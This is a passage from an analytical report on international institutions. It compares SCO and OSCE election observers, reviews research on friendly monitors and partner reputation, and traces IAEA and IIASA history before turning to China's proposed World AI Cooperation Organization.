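| Tajikistan, March 2025 | "Transparent, authentic and democratic" | Cancelled the mission because they had no guarantee of accreditation |
| Kyrgyzstan, November 2025 | "Transparent, credible, and democratic" | Voting good at 96% of polling stations observed; campaign restrictive; counting or tabulation poor at over a third of the places observed |
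| Kazakhstan, August 2026 | Transparent and democratic | Voting orderly; no political pluralism; over a third of observed counts poor; serious doubts about turnout figures |

The SCO's election statements hardly differ from one country to the next. SCO (2025) on Tajikistan and SCO (2025) on Kyrgyzstan both state that the vote met national law and international obligations, praise the voters' civic responsibility and congratulate the people. A reader could not tell which election had gone better. The OSCE-led statements are critical but distinguish good from bad. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2025), on the Kyrgyz election, praised the new voting machines and the efficient administration, and criticised the arrests of prominent politicians a week before the vote.

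Even the same fact can support opposite conclusions. Kyrgyzstan accredited 788 foreign observers. The Organization of Turkic States (OTS), another regional grouping, said its mission thought this made the election more transparent. ODIHR reported the same number, but also that only two Kyrgyz civic organisations had accreditation, with one observer each. New laws and a lack of money had kept most local groups away, and some feared retribution.

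The observers disagree partly because they use different standards. The SCO's observers mainly check whether an election follows the host's own law, while ODIHR also examines the law itself. If a new law bans independent candidates, an election without them is lawful, but voters still have less choice. However, the SCO's missions go beyond legality when they call an election democratic, and a dishonest count would break Kazakh law as well.

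Consensus alone doesn't explain why the SCO's verdicts are so mild, because the OSCE's member governments, including Russia and most of Central Asia, also decide by consensus. The important difference is that ODIHR doesn't need those governments to approve its findings. It published both statements the day after the vote, which left no time to negotiate them. SCO observers come from the secretariat and the member states, and most of those states have good reason to be lenient because they can expect the SCO to judge their own next election.

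ODIHR's weakness is that it cannot observe an election if the host refuses it access. Putz's *OSCE Cancels Tajikistan Parliamentary Election Observation Mission* reports that this happened in Tajikistan in 2025. The SCO praised that election, and there was no critical OSCE report to set against its praise.

When the SCO and the OSCE both judge an election, Western governments use the OSCE's verdict. The EU's diplomatic service, for example, cited ODIHR's conclusions when it responded to the Kazakh election (EEAS's *Kazakhstan* (2026)). We would expect this because EU states belong to the OSCE, so it is only modest evidence of the two bodies' quality. The near-identical SCO statements are better evidence.

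### How a friendly verdict blurs a critical one

The SCO's approval of an election may mislead most voters and many foreign officials, because they know little about who the observers are. It should be harmless if they knew that the SCO approves almost everything.

Suppose half of all elections are sound, and a careful monitor approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. If it criticises an election, the chance that the election was sound falls from 50% to 11%. If a second monitor that approves every election then approves this one, the chance is still 11%. But someone who mistakes the second monitor for another careful, independent one would raise their estimate to 36%.

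That person still thinks the election was probably flawed. But joining a protest is dangerous and suspending aid is serious, so people want to be fairly sure before doing either. Protest also depends on what people expect others to believe. After a single clear criticism, people know their neighbours have heard it too, but after two conflicting verdicts they have to guess what their neighbours believe. The friendly monitor can therefore help the government without convincing many people. Rival verdicts on the safety of an AI system could have a similar effect.

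Debre and Morgenbesser, two political scientists, call this strategy "mock compliance". A government that refuses all observers looks guilty, and one that admits only professional observers risks a bad report. Inviting "shadow" observers, who apply a lower standard, avoids both problems. Their examples are Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Egypt.

In *Competing Verdicts*, Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023) measured how disagreement between election observers affects protest and violence. They studied 328 elections with foreign observers, held between 1990 and 2012 in countries that were not liberal democracies. They used news reports to classify each mission's verdict, and counted protests, clashes and similar events over roughly the month after each election. When at least one mission rejected an election outright, another approved it 44% of the time. For an average election with two missions, their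 model predicts about 12 such events if both are critical, but fewer than two if they disagree.

The size of that drop is uncertain. Missions disagreed in only 9% of the elections that had several missions, so at most about 30 elections can account for the result. Governments also choose whom to invite, and those that are good at finding friendly observers may also be good at preventing protests in other ways. Morrison and colleagues tried to allow for this by controlling for the quality of the election and, in a further test, for censorship and repression. When they compared elections within the same country, disagreement reduced the number of events by about 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 39% and 93%.

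Experiments avoid the problem of who invites whom, because researchers randomly assign the verdicts people read. In a survey in Turkey, Morrison and colleagues found that people who read conflicting verdicts thought better of the election, and were less willing to support protests, than people who read only criticism. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, got a different result when they asked roughly 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed election in 2032. A critical report from the African Union or the European Union cut the average rating of the election's integrity by about two points on a ten-point scale. A favourable report from the East African Community, which the researchers treated as a low-quality monitor, did not bring the average back up. Strong supporters of the incumbent became more confident and opponents became less confident, and the two effects roughly cancelled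 out.

The Kenyans had lived through several disputed elections, one of which their Supreme Court annulled, and may have had firm views about whether to believe a government's excuses. Özkaraca and Pratt put the same dispute to people further away, 205 current and former US officials in a simulated policy meeting. Criticism from observers lowered the officials' confidence in the election by 25 points out of 100, and a friendly verdict restored about a third of that. The evidence is weak, since a difference this large would appear by chance about 9% of the time, and only about 2% of the officials contacted took part. But the result is worrying if true, because these are the people who decide whether a bad election has consequences. When the government attacked the critical observers instead, the officials also gained some confidence in the election, but they became less willing to keep giving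 aid, which did not happen with the friendly verdict.

By 2020, friendly monitors observed about as many elections as high-quality monitors did, according to research by Bush, Cottiero and Prather that Özkaraca and Pratt cite. Morrison and colleagues say the SCO and the CIS reliably approve deeply flawed elections. They also warn against assuming that Western observers are always right. Critics accused the Organization of American States of rejecting Bolivia's 2019 election too hastily and on faulty analysis, and European Parliament missions have been too generous to some post-Soviet governments. The Asian Network for Free Elections, meanwhile, has a good record of detailed criticism.

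Neither experiment involved the SCO, and citizens of its member states may hear more about the favourable verdict than the critical one. After the 2001 election in Belarus, state-controlled media gave more attention to the CIS's approval than to the OSCE's criticism. ODIHR describes Kazakhstan's media market today as state-dominated. A favourable verdict may work better in such a country than it did in Kenya.

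### What the SCO was built to do

It may be unfair to judge the SCO as an election monitor, since its charter does not mention elections. The organisation grew out of two agreements in the 1990s, in which China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan promised to build military confidence along their borders and reduce their forces there. These governments had recently faced one another across a militarised frontier and wanted security, and several also worried about separatists and uprisings at home. As part of the bargain, they promised not to interfere in one another's affairs.

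Consensus suits that purpose. Rashid Alimov, when he was secretary-general, defended it as a guarantee of equality among members, whatever their capabilities (Kazinform's *Secretary-General*). Tajikistan can block a decision just as China can, which must make it easier for Tajikistan to belong to an organisation with such a large neighbour. All six founders are still members, and four more states have joined.

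The SCO also keeps rival governments meeting. The Indian and Pakistani defence ministers both attended the Qingdao meeting soon after their countries had fought. Two days earlier, India's national security adviser met China's foreign minister in Beijing and discussed their border, according to CFR (2025). The governments might have talked anyway, but a regular meeting spares them the embarrassment of asking for one. If other members could outvote India on Kashmir, India would probably leave.

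The same bargain makes it hard for the SCO to criticise a member. In the Bishkek Declaration, the leaders said that stigmatising the state bodies of SCO members was unacceptable and breached international law. They also agreed that nobody should use AI to harm people's lives or health, or the sovereignty of states, and stressed the importance of a new memorandum on AI. If the SCO reported that a member's security service had misused AI, it would probably break the commitment not to stigmatise members' state bodies.

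Respect for sovereignty justifies the SCO's consensus rule better than it justifies its election missions. A government that believes outsiders should not judge elections does not need SCO observers either. If the SCO stopped sending them, its members could still cooperate on borders and terrorism, and voters would have one fewer assessment to interpret.

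## Does it matter who the other members are?

Outsiders discount the SCO's election verdicts partly because of which governments issue them. A body's membership may therefore affect its credibility regardless of its rules. Investors seem to judge countries by which other countries they associate with, while the public seems to react mainly to the state in charge. Western members have clearly brought money to China-founded institutions, but it is harder to show that they bring good supervision or a better reputation.

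### How investors judge a country by its partners

Investors usually charge a government more interest than they charge a very safe borrower such as the US Treasury. The difference, called the spread, reflects how much they worry about not being repaid. A government that refinances $20 billion of debt at a spread one percentage point lower saves $200 million a year.

Gray (2009), in *International Organization as a Seal of Approval*, used spreads from 1990 to 2006 to test whether the EU's approval reassured investors about post-communist countries applying to join. Applicants negotiate in chapters, each covering a policy area, and the EU closes a chapter when it accepts that the country meets its standards. By then the country has usually passed most of the necessary reforms, so if its spread falls when the chapter closes, investors are probably responding to the EU's judgement as well as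 to the reforms. Gray found that spreads fell when the EU closed chapters on domestic economic policy.

But closing a chapter also brought a country closer to EU subsidies, the single market and perhaps help in a crisis. Investors may have valued these more than the EU's opinion of the country. The EU also examined each applicant for years and could refuse to admit it, and few other organisations do either.

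*The Company You Keep in Comparative Perspective* (Gray, 2013) extended the test to emerging economies that joined other groups. Investors thought a country more likely to repay its debt if it joined a group with well-regarded members, and less likely if the members were badly regarded. *International Institutions and Sovereign Risk* (Gray, 2013) gives the example of Turkey, which had for decades belonged to NATO and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies. Yet investors demanded extra interest on its debt after it formed the Economic Cooperation Organization with Iran and Pakistan in 1985.

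These results are hard to interpret because governments choose their partners. A government that seeks closer ties with Iran may also be changing its economic policy, and investors could be reacting to the policy change.

In *The Company You Keep*, Hafner-Burton and Schneider studied foreign direct investment instead of debt, using nearly three decades of data on 128 countries and 426 organisations. Countries tended to attract more investment if they belonged to organisations whose other members treated investors well, especially if the organisation could enforce its rules. Countries saw no such benefit from belonging to organisations with risky members, even if the rules promised to protect investors. This result is milder than Gray's because belonging to such organisations did not clearly harm a country.

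Hafner-Burton and Schneider's examples are less convincing than their data. Investment in Mexico almost quadrupled after it joined the OECD in 1994, but its free trade agreement with the United States and Canada took effect the same year. Suriname attracted little investment after joining the Caribbean Community in 1995, which they connect with risky fellow members such as Haiti, but Haiti did not become a full member until 2002. Hafner-Burton and Schneider call the Mexican case anecdotal and accept that many other things affect investors' decisions.

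Both sets of studies find that good partners make a government's promises more believable, at least to people with money at stake. But these people care mostly about whether a country will pay its debts and respect contracts. A country with an excellent record on both could still be a poor judge of its own AI companies.

### What the public thinks of the state in charge

Survey experiments avoid the problem that governments choose their partners, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In *China's Leadership of IOs*, Arias and Hulvey (2024) told each of 533 Brazilians and 537 French people that the new head of a UN body was Swiss, American or Chinese. They then combined answers to several questions into a measure of how legitimate people thought the UN was.

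Having a Chinese head rather than a Swiss one lowered the UN's perceived legitimacy by about nine percentage points. The fall was about ten points in France and seven in Brazil, which has much warmer relations with China. An American head lowered it by about five points overall. The American effect was not statistically significant in Brazil alone, but the study had fewer than 200 Brazilians in each group and could easily have missed a small effect. People seem to dislike great powers running the UN, especially China.

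China itself gained from holding the post. French trust in China rose by about six points, and Brazilians became seven points more likely to prefer China to the United States as the world's leading power. A sponsor that leads an organisation can therefore improve its own image while damaging the organisation's.

The distrust may also be out of proportion to what Chinese agency heads do. Arias and Hulvey examined 12,481 projects at 11 UN agencies between 1988 and 2022, and found little sign that agencies with Chinese heads favoured China's partners. They also asked 200 people who had worked for international organisations to choose between hypothetical projects. Those told that their chief was Chinese were no more likely to favour projects that China might be expected to like. These were established agencies with almost universal membership, so a new body with a Chinese sponsor might behave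 differently. Even so, the results suggest that public suspicion is not good evidence of actual bias.

Deo, Hallerberg and colleagues (2024) tested opinions of the AIIB itself in *Responses to the Rise of (Multilateral) Chinese Finance*. They interviewed 2,572 people in four Indian cities about an imaginary road safety project. Some heard that their local government would pay for it alone, and others heard that the World Bank or the AIIB would help pay. Everyone in the AIIB groups heard that the bank had 103 members, including India, but only half heard that its headquarters was in Beijing.

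| Who would pay for the project | Average approval, from −2 to +2 |
|---|---|
| Local government alone | 1.57 |
| With the World Bank | 1.56 |
| With the World Bank, "in Washington, D.C." | 1.44 |
| With the AIIB | 1.46 |
| With the AIIB, "in Beijing, China" | 1.20 |

Most people still approved of the project when they heard that the bank was based in Beijing, but their trust in those carrying it out was 0.70, compared with 1.04 when the funding was local. When the interviewers offered to replace the AIIB with the World Bank, 24% of people who had not heard where the AIIB was based chose to keep it, compared with 10% of those who had. Many gave dislike of China as their reason for switching. Hearing that the bank was based in Washington also lowered approval a little, but people expected a better road project from a bank based there.

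The sample was not representative, since 70% were under 35 and most were men. Only 13% of those asked had heard of the AIIB, so many were reacting to a two-sentence description. Even so, the experiment suggests that a long membership list does little to reassure people who distrust the host. The interviewers did not mention that Germany, Britain and Australia were among the 103 members, which might have changed the result.

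Li similarly argues that a rival's national in a key position can make an organisation seem less legitimate. Li bases this on a survey experiment with Americans about a World Court ruling against the United States, which varied the nationality of the judge with the deciding vote.

There is less direct evidence on whether democratic members make an organisation more trusted. The closest is Chu's *Social Cues* (2025), which is about humanitarian war. Chu argues that approval by NATO's liberal democracies wins over citizens and policymakers in other liberal democracies because people want their country to fit in with its peers. If this is also true of other organisations, democratic members would reassure people in Paris or Ottawa much more than people in Jakarta.

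Public opinion may have little influence anyway. *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025) reviews an experiment in which national politicians considered public opinion when deciding how much authority and money to give international organisations. It also describes an opposing view, that citizens follow these organisations too little for governments to worry about their opinions. India's dealings with the AIIB fit that view better, since its government has become the bank's largest borrower despite its citizens' distrust of China.

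### The bank that lost its European members

The Soviet Union and its allies founded the International Investment Bank in 1970 to finance projects across the Soviet bloc. After the bloc collapsed, the bank did little for two decades, until Russia and the other shareholders revived it in the 2010s. By then five of its nine members belonged to the EU: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. The others were Cuba, Mongolia, Vietnam and Russia, which was the largest shareholder with a little under half of the capital.

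In 2019 the bank moved its headquarters from Moscow to Budapest. Hungary gave the bank and its staff extensive legal immunities, which led critics to warn that Russian intelligence officers could use it as cover. But the European members made the bank look much less Russian to investors. It had credit ratings in the single-A range and sold bonds in Hungarian forints, Czech koruna and Romanian lei.

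Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By early March the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria had all said they would leave the International Investment Bank, and rating agencies soon downgraded it. Hungary stayed for another year. On 12 April 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned the bank and three of its current or former executives, and said the bank's presence in Budapest helped Russia expand its intelligence activities in Europe. Hungary announced the next day that it was leaving too. The bank then decided to move back to Russia.

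The European governments left because of what the bank's largest shareholder had done elsewhere, which the bank could do nothing about, and not because of a bad loan or a rigged vote. The United States, which had never been a member, did more than any other government to end the bank's time in Budapest. European membership had helped the bank raise money, but it did not persuade the US government that the bank was independent of Moscow.

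The AIIB has not faced a test as extreme as an invasion. Canada froze its participation in 2023, but no other Western member followed. The AIIB is also far larger than the Budapest bank, and its Western members have better credit ratings than the members that bank lost. But a war over Taiwan could put those Western members in much the same position as the Czechs and Slovaks in 2022.

If these members left the AIIB, some of their support would continue. Under the bank's charter, a withdrawal takes effect after at least six months, and a former member remains liable for its share of earlier commitments until borrowers have repaid the loans. Bondholders would therefore keep some protection, but the bank would lose the departing members' backing for new loans and probably many of the investors who had bought its bonds because of those members.

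### Money, supervision and reputation

The most measurable effect of Western membership has been financial. Promises of support from AAA-rated governments help the AIIB get better credit ratings from Western agencies than the NDB, which has no such backing. The Budapest bank lost this kind of support within two weeks. Western money makes a bank stronger and its borrowing cheaper, but a bank can operate without it, as the NDB has lent a lot without a Western member.

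A body can hire Western experts without having Western members. The AIIB relied on American veterans of the World Bank for its charter and safeguards, although the United States never joined. Experts may be more willing to apply if their country is a member, but its membership is not essential.

Supervision, by contrast, requires membership, because only members can appoint directors, vote on policies and demand an explanation from managers. In principle this is the best reason to want Western members in a China-founded body, but the evidence from the AIIB is mixed. Its directors have questioned some projects, and the Western members together can block attempts to weaken the bank's safeguards. But the board has never rejected a project, and after ten years with Western members the bank's complaints office had not registered a single case.

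The contrast between the SCO's and the OSCE's election missions also suggests that rules matter more than whether Western governments are members. Western governments could have joined a body like the SCO and achieved very little if every finding still required consensus.

Whether the other members improve an institution's reputation depends on the audience. Gray's work and that of Hafner-Burton and Schneider suggest that investors view a country more favorably when it joins organizations with reputable members. It is much less clear that the public does. Arias and Hulvey, and separately Deo and colleagues, show that a Chinese leader or headquarters lowers trust, but neither study tested whether Western members would restore it. Western governments may be the audience most easily reassured by other Western members. France, Germany and Italy, for example, followed Britain into the AIIB within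 days.

### Where Western approval counts for less

Many governments would object to measuring credibility this way. They might ask why a body that serves mainly Asian, African and Latin American states should need approval from Europe. Neither the AIIB nor WAICO needed a G7 member to attract its first two dozen governments.

A vote at the United Nations supports the objection. In October 2022 Western governments asked the UN Human Rights Council to debate China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, after the UN's own human rights office had reported serious abuses. The Council refused by 19 votes to 17, with Indonesia, Pakistan, Senegal, Namibia and Bolivia among those voting against. But 11 states abstained, including India, Brazil, Mexico and Malaysia, and some of those that sided with China may have been protecting trade or loans. The vote is therefore better evidence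 that the governments voting no would not follow the West on China than that they trusted Beijing.

Surveys of ordinary people are less favourable to China than that vote. *Foreign Borrowing, Sovereignty, and Public Opinion in the Global South* (Bulman, Leng and Ratigan, 2025) reports an experiment in nine middle-income countries across three regions. According to Dellmuth and Tallberg's summary, people tended to prefer loans from the IMF, the World Bank or private lenders to loans from the United States, and they liked Chinese loans least. The preference for the IMF is surprising because people in such countries have often protested against it.

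Bulman and colleagues propose sovereignty as the explanation. People dislike foreign debt that seems to give another state power over their own, and a loan from one large government looks more threatening than a loan from an organisation with many members. Dellmuth and Tallberg also cite earlier research in which organisations that gave major powers a special say lost support in other countries. The World Bank gives the United States such a say, so people may not know its voting rules or may mind them less than a direct loan.

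The objection is right that Western approval is a poor measure of legitimacy outside the West. But Brazilians, like the French, thought less of the UN under a Chinese head, so people in developing countries will not necessarily trust a China-founded body just because the West distrusts it. Western members might help it gain trust in those countries by making it look less controlled by one state. Brazil, India or Indonesia could do the same, perhaps more effectively, if they had enough votes to block something the sponsor wanted.

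## When have rival powers trusted a technical body that the other side proposed?

None of the China-founded bodies inspects dangerous technology, so they offer little evidence about whether a government would accept inspectors from an organisation its rival proposed. Two organisations that the United States proposed during the Cold War are closer precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the model for proposals of an "IAEA for AI", checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) brought scientists from both blocs together in Austria. The Soviet Union joined both, but it opposed the IAEA's inspections for years, until it had its own reasons to support them.

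### A proposal the Soviet Union first refused

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Under his plan, the nuclear powers would give part of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international bank, which would supply civilian projects. This would leave the powers with less material for bombs.

The Soviet government wanted all states to renounce nuclear weapons first. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that the plan would spread weapons-grade material around the world. His concern was valid, since reactors produce plutonium. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* quotes an American official who had to explain to the US secretary of state that Molotov was the better informed of the two.

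In May 1954 the US government told Moscow that it would set up the International Atomic Energy Agency with or without Soviet participation. The United States Delegation (1956) reported that almost a year of direct talks had produced no agreement. The Americans then worked on a draft statute with seven friendly countries, most of them uranium producers. They planned to finish the text and open the agency before inviting everyone else to join.

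Under this plan, the Soviet Union stood to lose by waiting. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in reactor fuel and some bombs. According to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the Soviet government hoped for political influence and scientific collaboration, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian nuclear energy. Sixty years later, the US government faced a similar choice about joining the AIIB and decided not to.

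The Soviet Union joined the negotiations late but still influenced the statute. At its suggestion the negotiating group grew to twelve, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined in February 1956. Most of the existing draft remained, but India redesigned the agency's board, and the Soviet Union won a clause requiring the agency to report security questions to the UN Security Council. The board could find a country in breach by majority vote, but the Soviet Union could veto any Council action in response. A conference in New York approved the statute in October 1956, and it took effect the following July. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the success of the negotiations was their most significant feature.

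### A board built around the capable states

The board of governors appoints inspectors and judges whether countries have kept their commitments, so governments argued hard over who would sit on it. Israel complained that no major international organisation chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method" as the one in an early draft. India's replacement for that method was hardly simpler. The table lists the members of the first board, as recorded in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026).

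| Seats | Who qualified | First holders |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The states most advanced in nuclear technology | Canada, France, Soviet Union, UK, US |
| 5 | The most advanced state in each region without one of those five | Australia, Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa |
| 2 | Other uranium producers, taking turns | Czechoslovakia, Portugal |
| 1 | A supplier of technical assistance | Sweden |
| 10 | States elected by all the members, with regard to regional balance | Argentina, Egypt, Guatemala, Indonesia, Italy, Pakistan, Peru, Romania, South Korea, Turkey |

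The outgoing board filled the first 13 seats each year, and the ten most technically advanced states could expect to keep theirs as long as they kept their lead. This favored the twelve countries that negotiated the rules, since nine of them got one of those ten seats and the other three got a place every second year.

Each governor has one vote, and no country, including the United States, has a veto. The budget needs two-thirds of the votes cast and almost everything else needs a simple majority, according to the statute's text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). The Soviet Union and its two allies on the first board had three of the 23 votes, so if every governor voted, they needed five more to block a budget. The Soviet Union tried to raise the threshold to three-quarters, so that they would need only three more, but the New York conference refused.

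The Soviet Union therefore had a secure seat but could expect to lose most votes. By 1961 it was complaining of an "automatic voting majority" for the Western powers and their allies, and wanted to divide the board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries.

### The first two directors general

Many delegations had expected the first director general to be a scientist from a neutral country, and often mentioned Harry Brynielsson, who ran Sweden's atomic energy company. In August 1957 the New York Times reported that the United States would propose Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman. The Soviet delegates put their preference for a neutral candidate on record but did not insist on a vote. A Czechoslovak diplomat became the board's first chairman, apparently in return.

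The Soviet Union feared that the United States would use the IAEA as an instrument of its policy, and Cole's appointment increased that fear. But Cole did not simply follow US policy. By the end of 1959 the US government had signed nuclear agreements with 42 countries, and he criticised it for supplying them directly instead of through the agency. He also fought unsuccessfully against its decision to accept inspections by Euratom, the western European nuclear community, in place of the IAEA's. The United States probably did as much as the Soviet Union to keep the agency weak.

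The board met 84 times between October 1957 and June 1958, and it took at least 25 meetings to decide whether to recruit the first staff for safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and nuclear accounting. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, said that the Cold War raged more violently there than in the UN.

When Cole's term ended in 1961, the Americans backed Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist of the kind the Soviet Union had wanted four years earlier. But Soviet officials now thought it was a socialist's turn. They proposed a three-man leadership under a Bulgarian, then supported an Indonesian diplomat, but the members confirmed Eklund by 46 votes to 16. The Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out and announced that he would not speak to Eklund or answer his letters. Soviet officials were now describing safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had designed to throttle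 developing countries' nuclear progress.

### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

In 1963 the Soviet Union dropped its hostility to the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, even though it had not won the equal division of seats it wanted. The board had gained two elected seats, but its voting rules were the same and Eklund still ran the agency, so the agency's design does not explain the change.

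Fischer attributes the change to both superpowers now wanting to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. France had acquired them in 1960. There were rumours about Israel, and French, German and Italian politicians had held half-secret talks suggesting that West Germany and Italy might get the bomb too. President Kennedy spoke of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the mid-1970s. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened both governments and may have made them more willing to cooperate in general. But fear of new nuclear powers explains why they chose safeguards, which a general thaw would not. China first tested a bomb in 1964, after the policy had changed, so its test can only have strengthened the new policy.

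Neither superpower had to give up much. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers have only volunteered to open some of their civilian activities to inspectors. The IAEA is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree to inspect other countries, but much weaker evidence that they would let a common body inspect their own most dangerous work.

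Until 1971 the government in Taiwan represented China at the agency, because the United States could gather enough votes whenever the Soviet Union challenged this arrangement. Beijing decided to join in 1983 and became a member in 1984, twenty years after its first nuclear test. That year the members adopted an amendment to give it a reserved seat, and the amendment took effect in 1990. The group of most advanced states eventually grew from five to ten, making room for China without displacing Japan. As one of the five recognised nuclear powers, China had no duty to open its weapons programme to the agency.

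### An institute without governments

IIASA began as a foreign policy project. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson wanted to improve relations with the Soviet bloc, and his advisers suggested an institute to study problems that all advanced economies shared, such as pollution, traffic and the management of large enterprises. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald 1998) describes the six years of talks that followed. McDonald worked at the institute, which may have influenced his judgment of its success.

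East Germany was the main obstacle. West Germany and the United States did not recognise it and would not sign a treaty alongside it, so the negotiators made scientific academies and similar organisations the members instead of governments. Even so, the Soviet, Polish and East German delegates missed the first meeting of experts in June 1968 because of tension over Berlin, and Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia that August. But the Soviet negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani, was back in talks by October.

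Organisations from twelve countries founded the institute in October 1972. Its first director was American, and Gvishiani chaired its council. The two superpowers had each agreed to pay a third of the costs, and the others would share the rest. A draft charter allowed the council to decide by simple majority, but only with three-quarters of the founders. That meant nine founders, so neither the seven Western members nor the five from the Soviet bloc could meet the requirement alone. In practice the council decided nearly everything by consensus.

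The veto did not keep the United States in IIASA. In 1981 the Reagan administration cut the budget for international science, and the National Science Foundation, which paid the American dues, stopped funding the institute. The foundation cited other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity, and the administration later added national security. A British magazine had accused a Soviet official at the institute of spying, which he denied. The White House was also angry about martial law in Poland. The National Academy of Sciences, the American member, reviewed classified documents and still thought it should remain a member, but without the government's support it withdrew at the end of 1982.

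American membership survived because IIASA was non-governmental, so a private body, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, could take over the seat in January 1983. It raised $1.15 million, or 57% of that year's dues. Britain's Royal Society left. The Soviet leadership also decided to leave, but changed course after Gvishiani and his allies won over Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. The White House renewed its support in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. IIASA lists the Russian Academy of Sciences as the successor to the Soviet member. In its *Annual Report 2025*, IIASA welcomes China's decision to double its contribution from 2026, after a year of financial strain.

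### What made trust possible

A common interest made the biggest difference at the IAEA. The Soviet Union had a reserved seat from the start, but it supported the agency's inspections only when both superpowers feared the same thing. At IIASA their interests were different but compatible. The Soviet Union wanted to learn American methods of forecasting and management, and the US government hoped that contact would gradually liberalise the Soviet system. Those interests were enough to found a research institute, but a new US president who preferred to isolate the Soviet Union had little reason to keep funding it.

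Technical staff seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Eklund was a neutral scientist throughout, but Emelyanov would not speak to him in 1961, while the Soviet Union fully supported his reappointment in 1965. Good scientists could make use of the superpowers' cooperation but could not bring it about. IIASA depended more on good scientists because it had little to offer but research. Its first director was Howard Raiffa, a Harvard mathematician. According to IIASA, he was the only member of Johnson's negotiating team whom the Nixon administration kept, because he was "supposedly apolitical". Raiffa at first had to recruit Soviet researchers from an official list, but he could reject everyone on it and ask for more names.

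Both bodies began with limited tasks. The IAEA had planned to do more, but its fuel bank never worked. It trained scientists, opened a laboratory and, in 1959, applied its first safeguards, to three tons of uranium that Canada had supplied to Japan. By 1961, some observers doubted that the agency had been worth creating.

But the IAEA's statute already allowed it to do much more. In 1956 Thailand, probably prompted by the United States, proposed letting any state request safeguards on its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking for inspectors. The resulting clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Starting small worked because the agency already had the legal powers when the superpowers finally wanted it to use them.

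IIASA kept its tasks limited for much longer. It avoided military subjects, and in 1974 its council rejected even a summer exercise on the law of the sea as too political. This caution probably helped it survive, but it also makes IIASA a poor guide to how rivals would treat a body that had to judge them. McDonald found little evidence that what its researchers learned about one another systematically reached policymakers in any member country.

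Reserving board seats for the capable states kept the Soviet Union in the IAEA during the agency's worst years, but put the other members at a disadvantage. In 1956 India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the board, the atomic age would see a colonial situation "as bad or worse" than any before it. In 1961 the members voted to add two elected seats, partly to improve representation for Africa and the Middle East, but did not elect the African candidate at the same conference. Ghana and Tunisia then attended the board without a vote. IIASA avoided this problem by starting with a small group of industrialised countries, which a global body could not do.

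The United States hosted neither the IAEA nor IIASA. Vienna suited the IAEA because Austria was neutral and lay between the two blocs. The Americans preferred London or Paris for IIASA because they thought Western researchers would be easier to recruit there, but the Soviet Union wanted Vienna and Austria offered better financial terms. China, by contrast, hosts the headquarters of the AIIB, the NDB, the SCO and WAICO.

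## What has China built in the World AI Cooperation Organization?

As of November 2026, WAICO did not yet legally exist, because only China was known to have ratified its founding agreement. The agreement sets up a forum where governments can share civilian AI technology and coordinate policy. It gives no one the power to inspect AI developers, and only a small part of it concerns safety.

### From proposal to ratification

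Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presented it as part of an effort to make AI governance more open and equitable. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described a more ambitious body that would set global standards on safety, ethics and interoperability. The proposal built on an initiative China announced in 2023. According to SESEC, that initiative's principles include respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI and treating AI as a public good under the UN.

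Xi took the proposal to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November, and by June 2026 officials were stepping up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). But before the signing ceremony, no government had formally announced that it would join, as The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* noted, citing Reuters.

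The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, but the text that the 29 governments had signed was not yet public. Two days later, Hárs (2026) wrote in *WAICO emerges* that it had circulated only among the governments that China invited. The European governments that joined the AIIB late as founders had at least taken part in the last few meetings on its charter.

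Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By 9 November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, though it did not name the latest to join.

China's ratification decision of 6 November, which Xinhua published in full, is a single sentence with no reservations. WAICO still needs two of the three required ratifications, which should not be hard to find among the 37 other signatories. The AIIB's charter required ten ratifications from states that together held at least half of the initial capital, so China could not have opened that bank with only two other countries.

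### What the agreement allows

Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, expand international cooperation on fair terms, close the gap in access to AI, and collectively address the risks of AI while promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy systems.

Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI and lists six functions:

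- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it
- cooperating on capacity building
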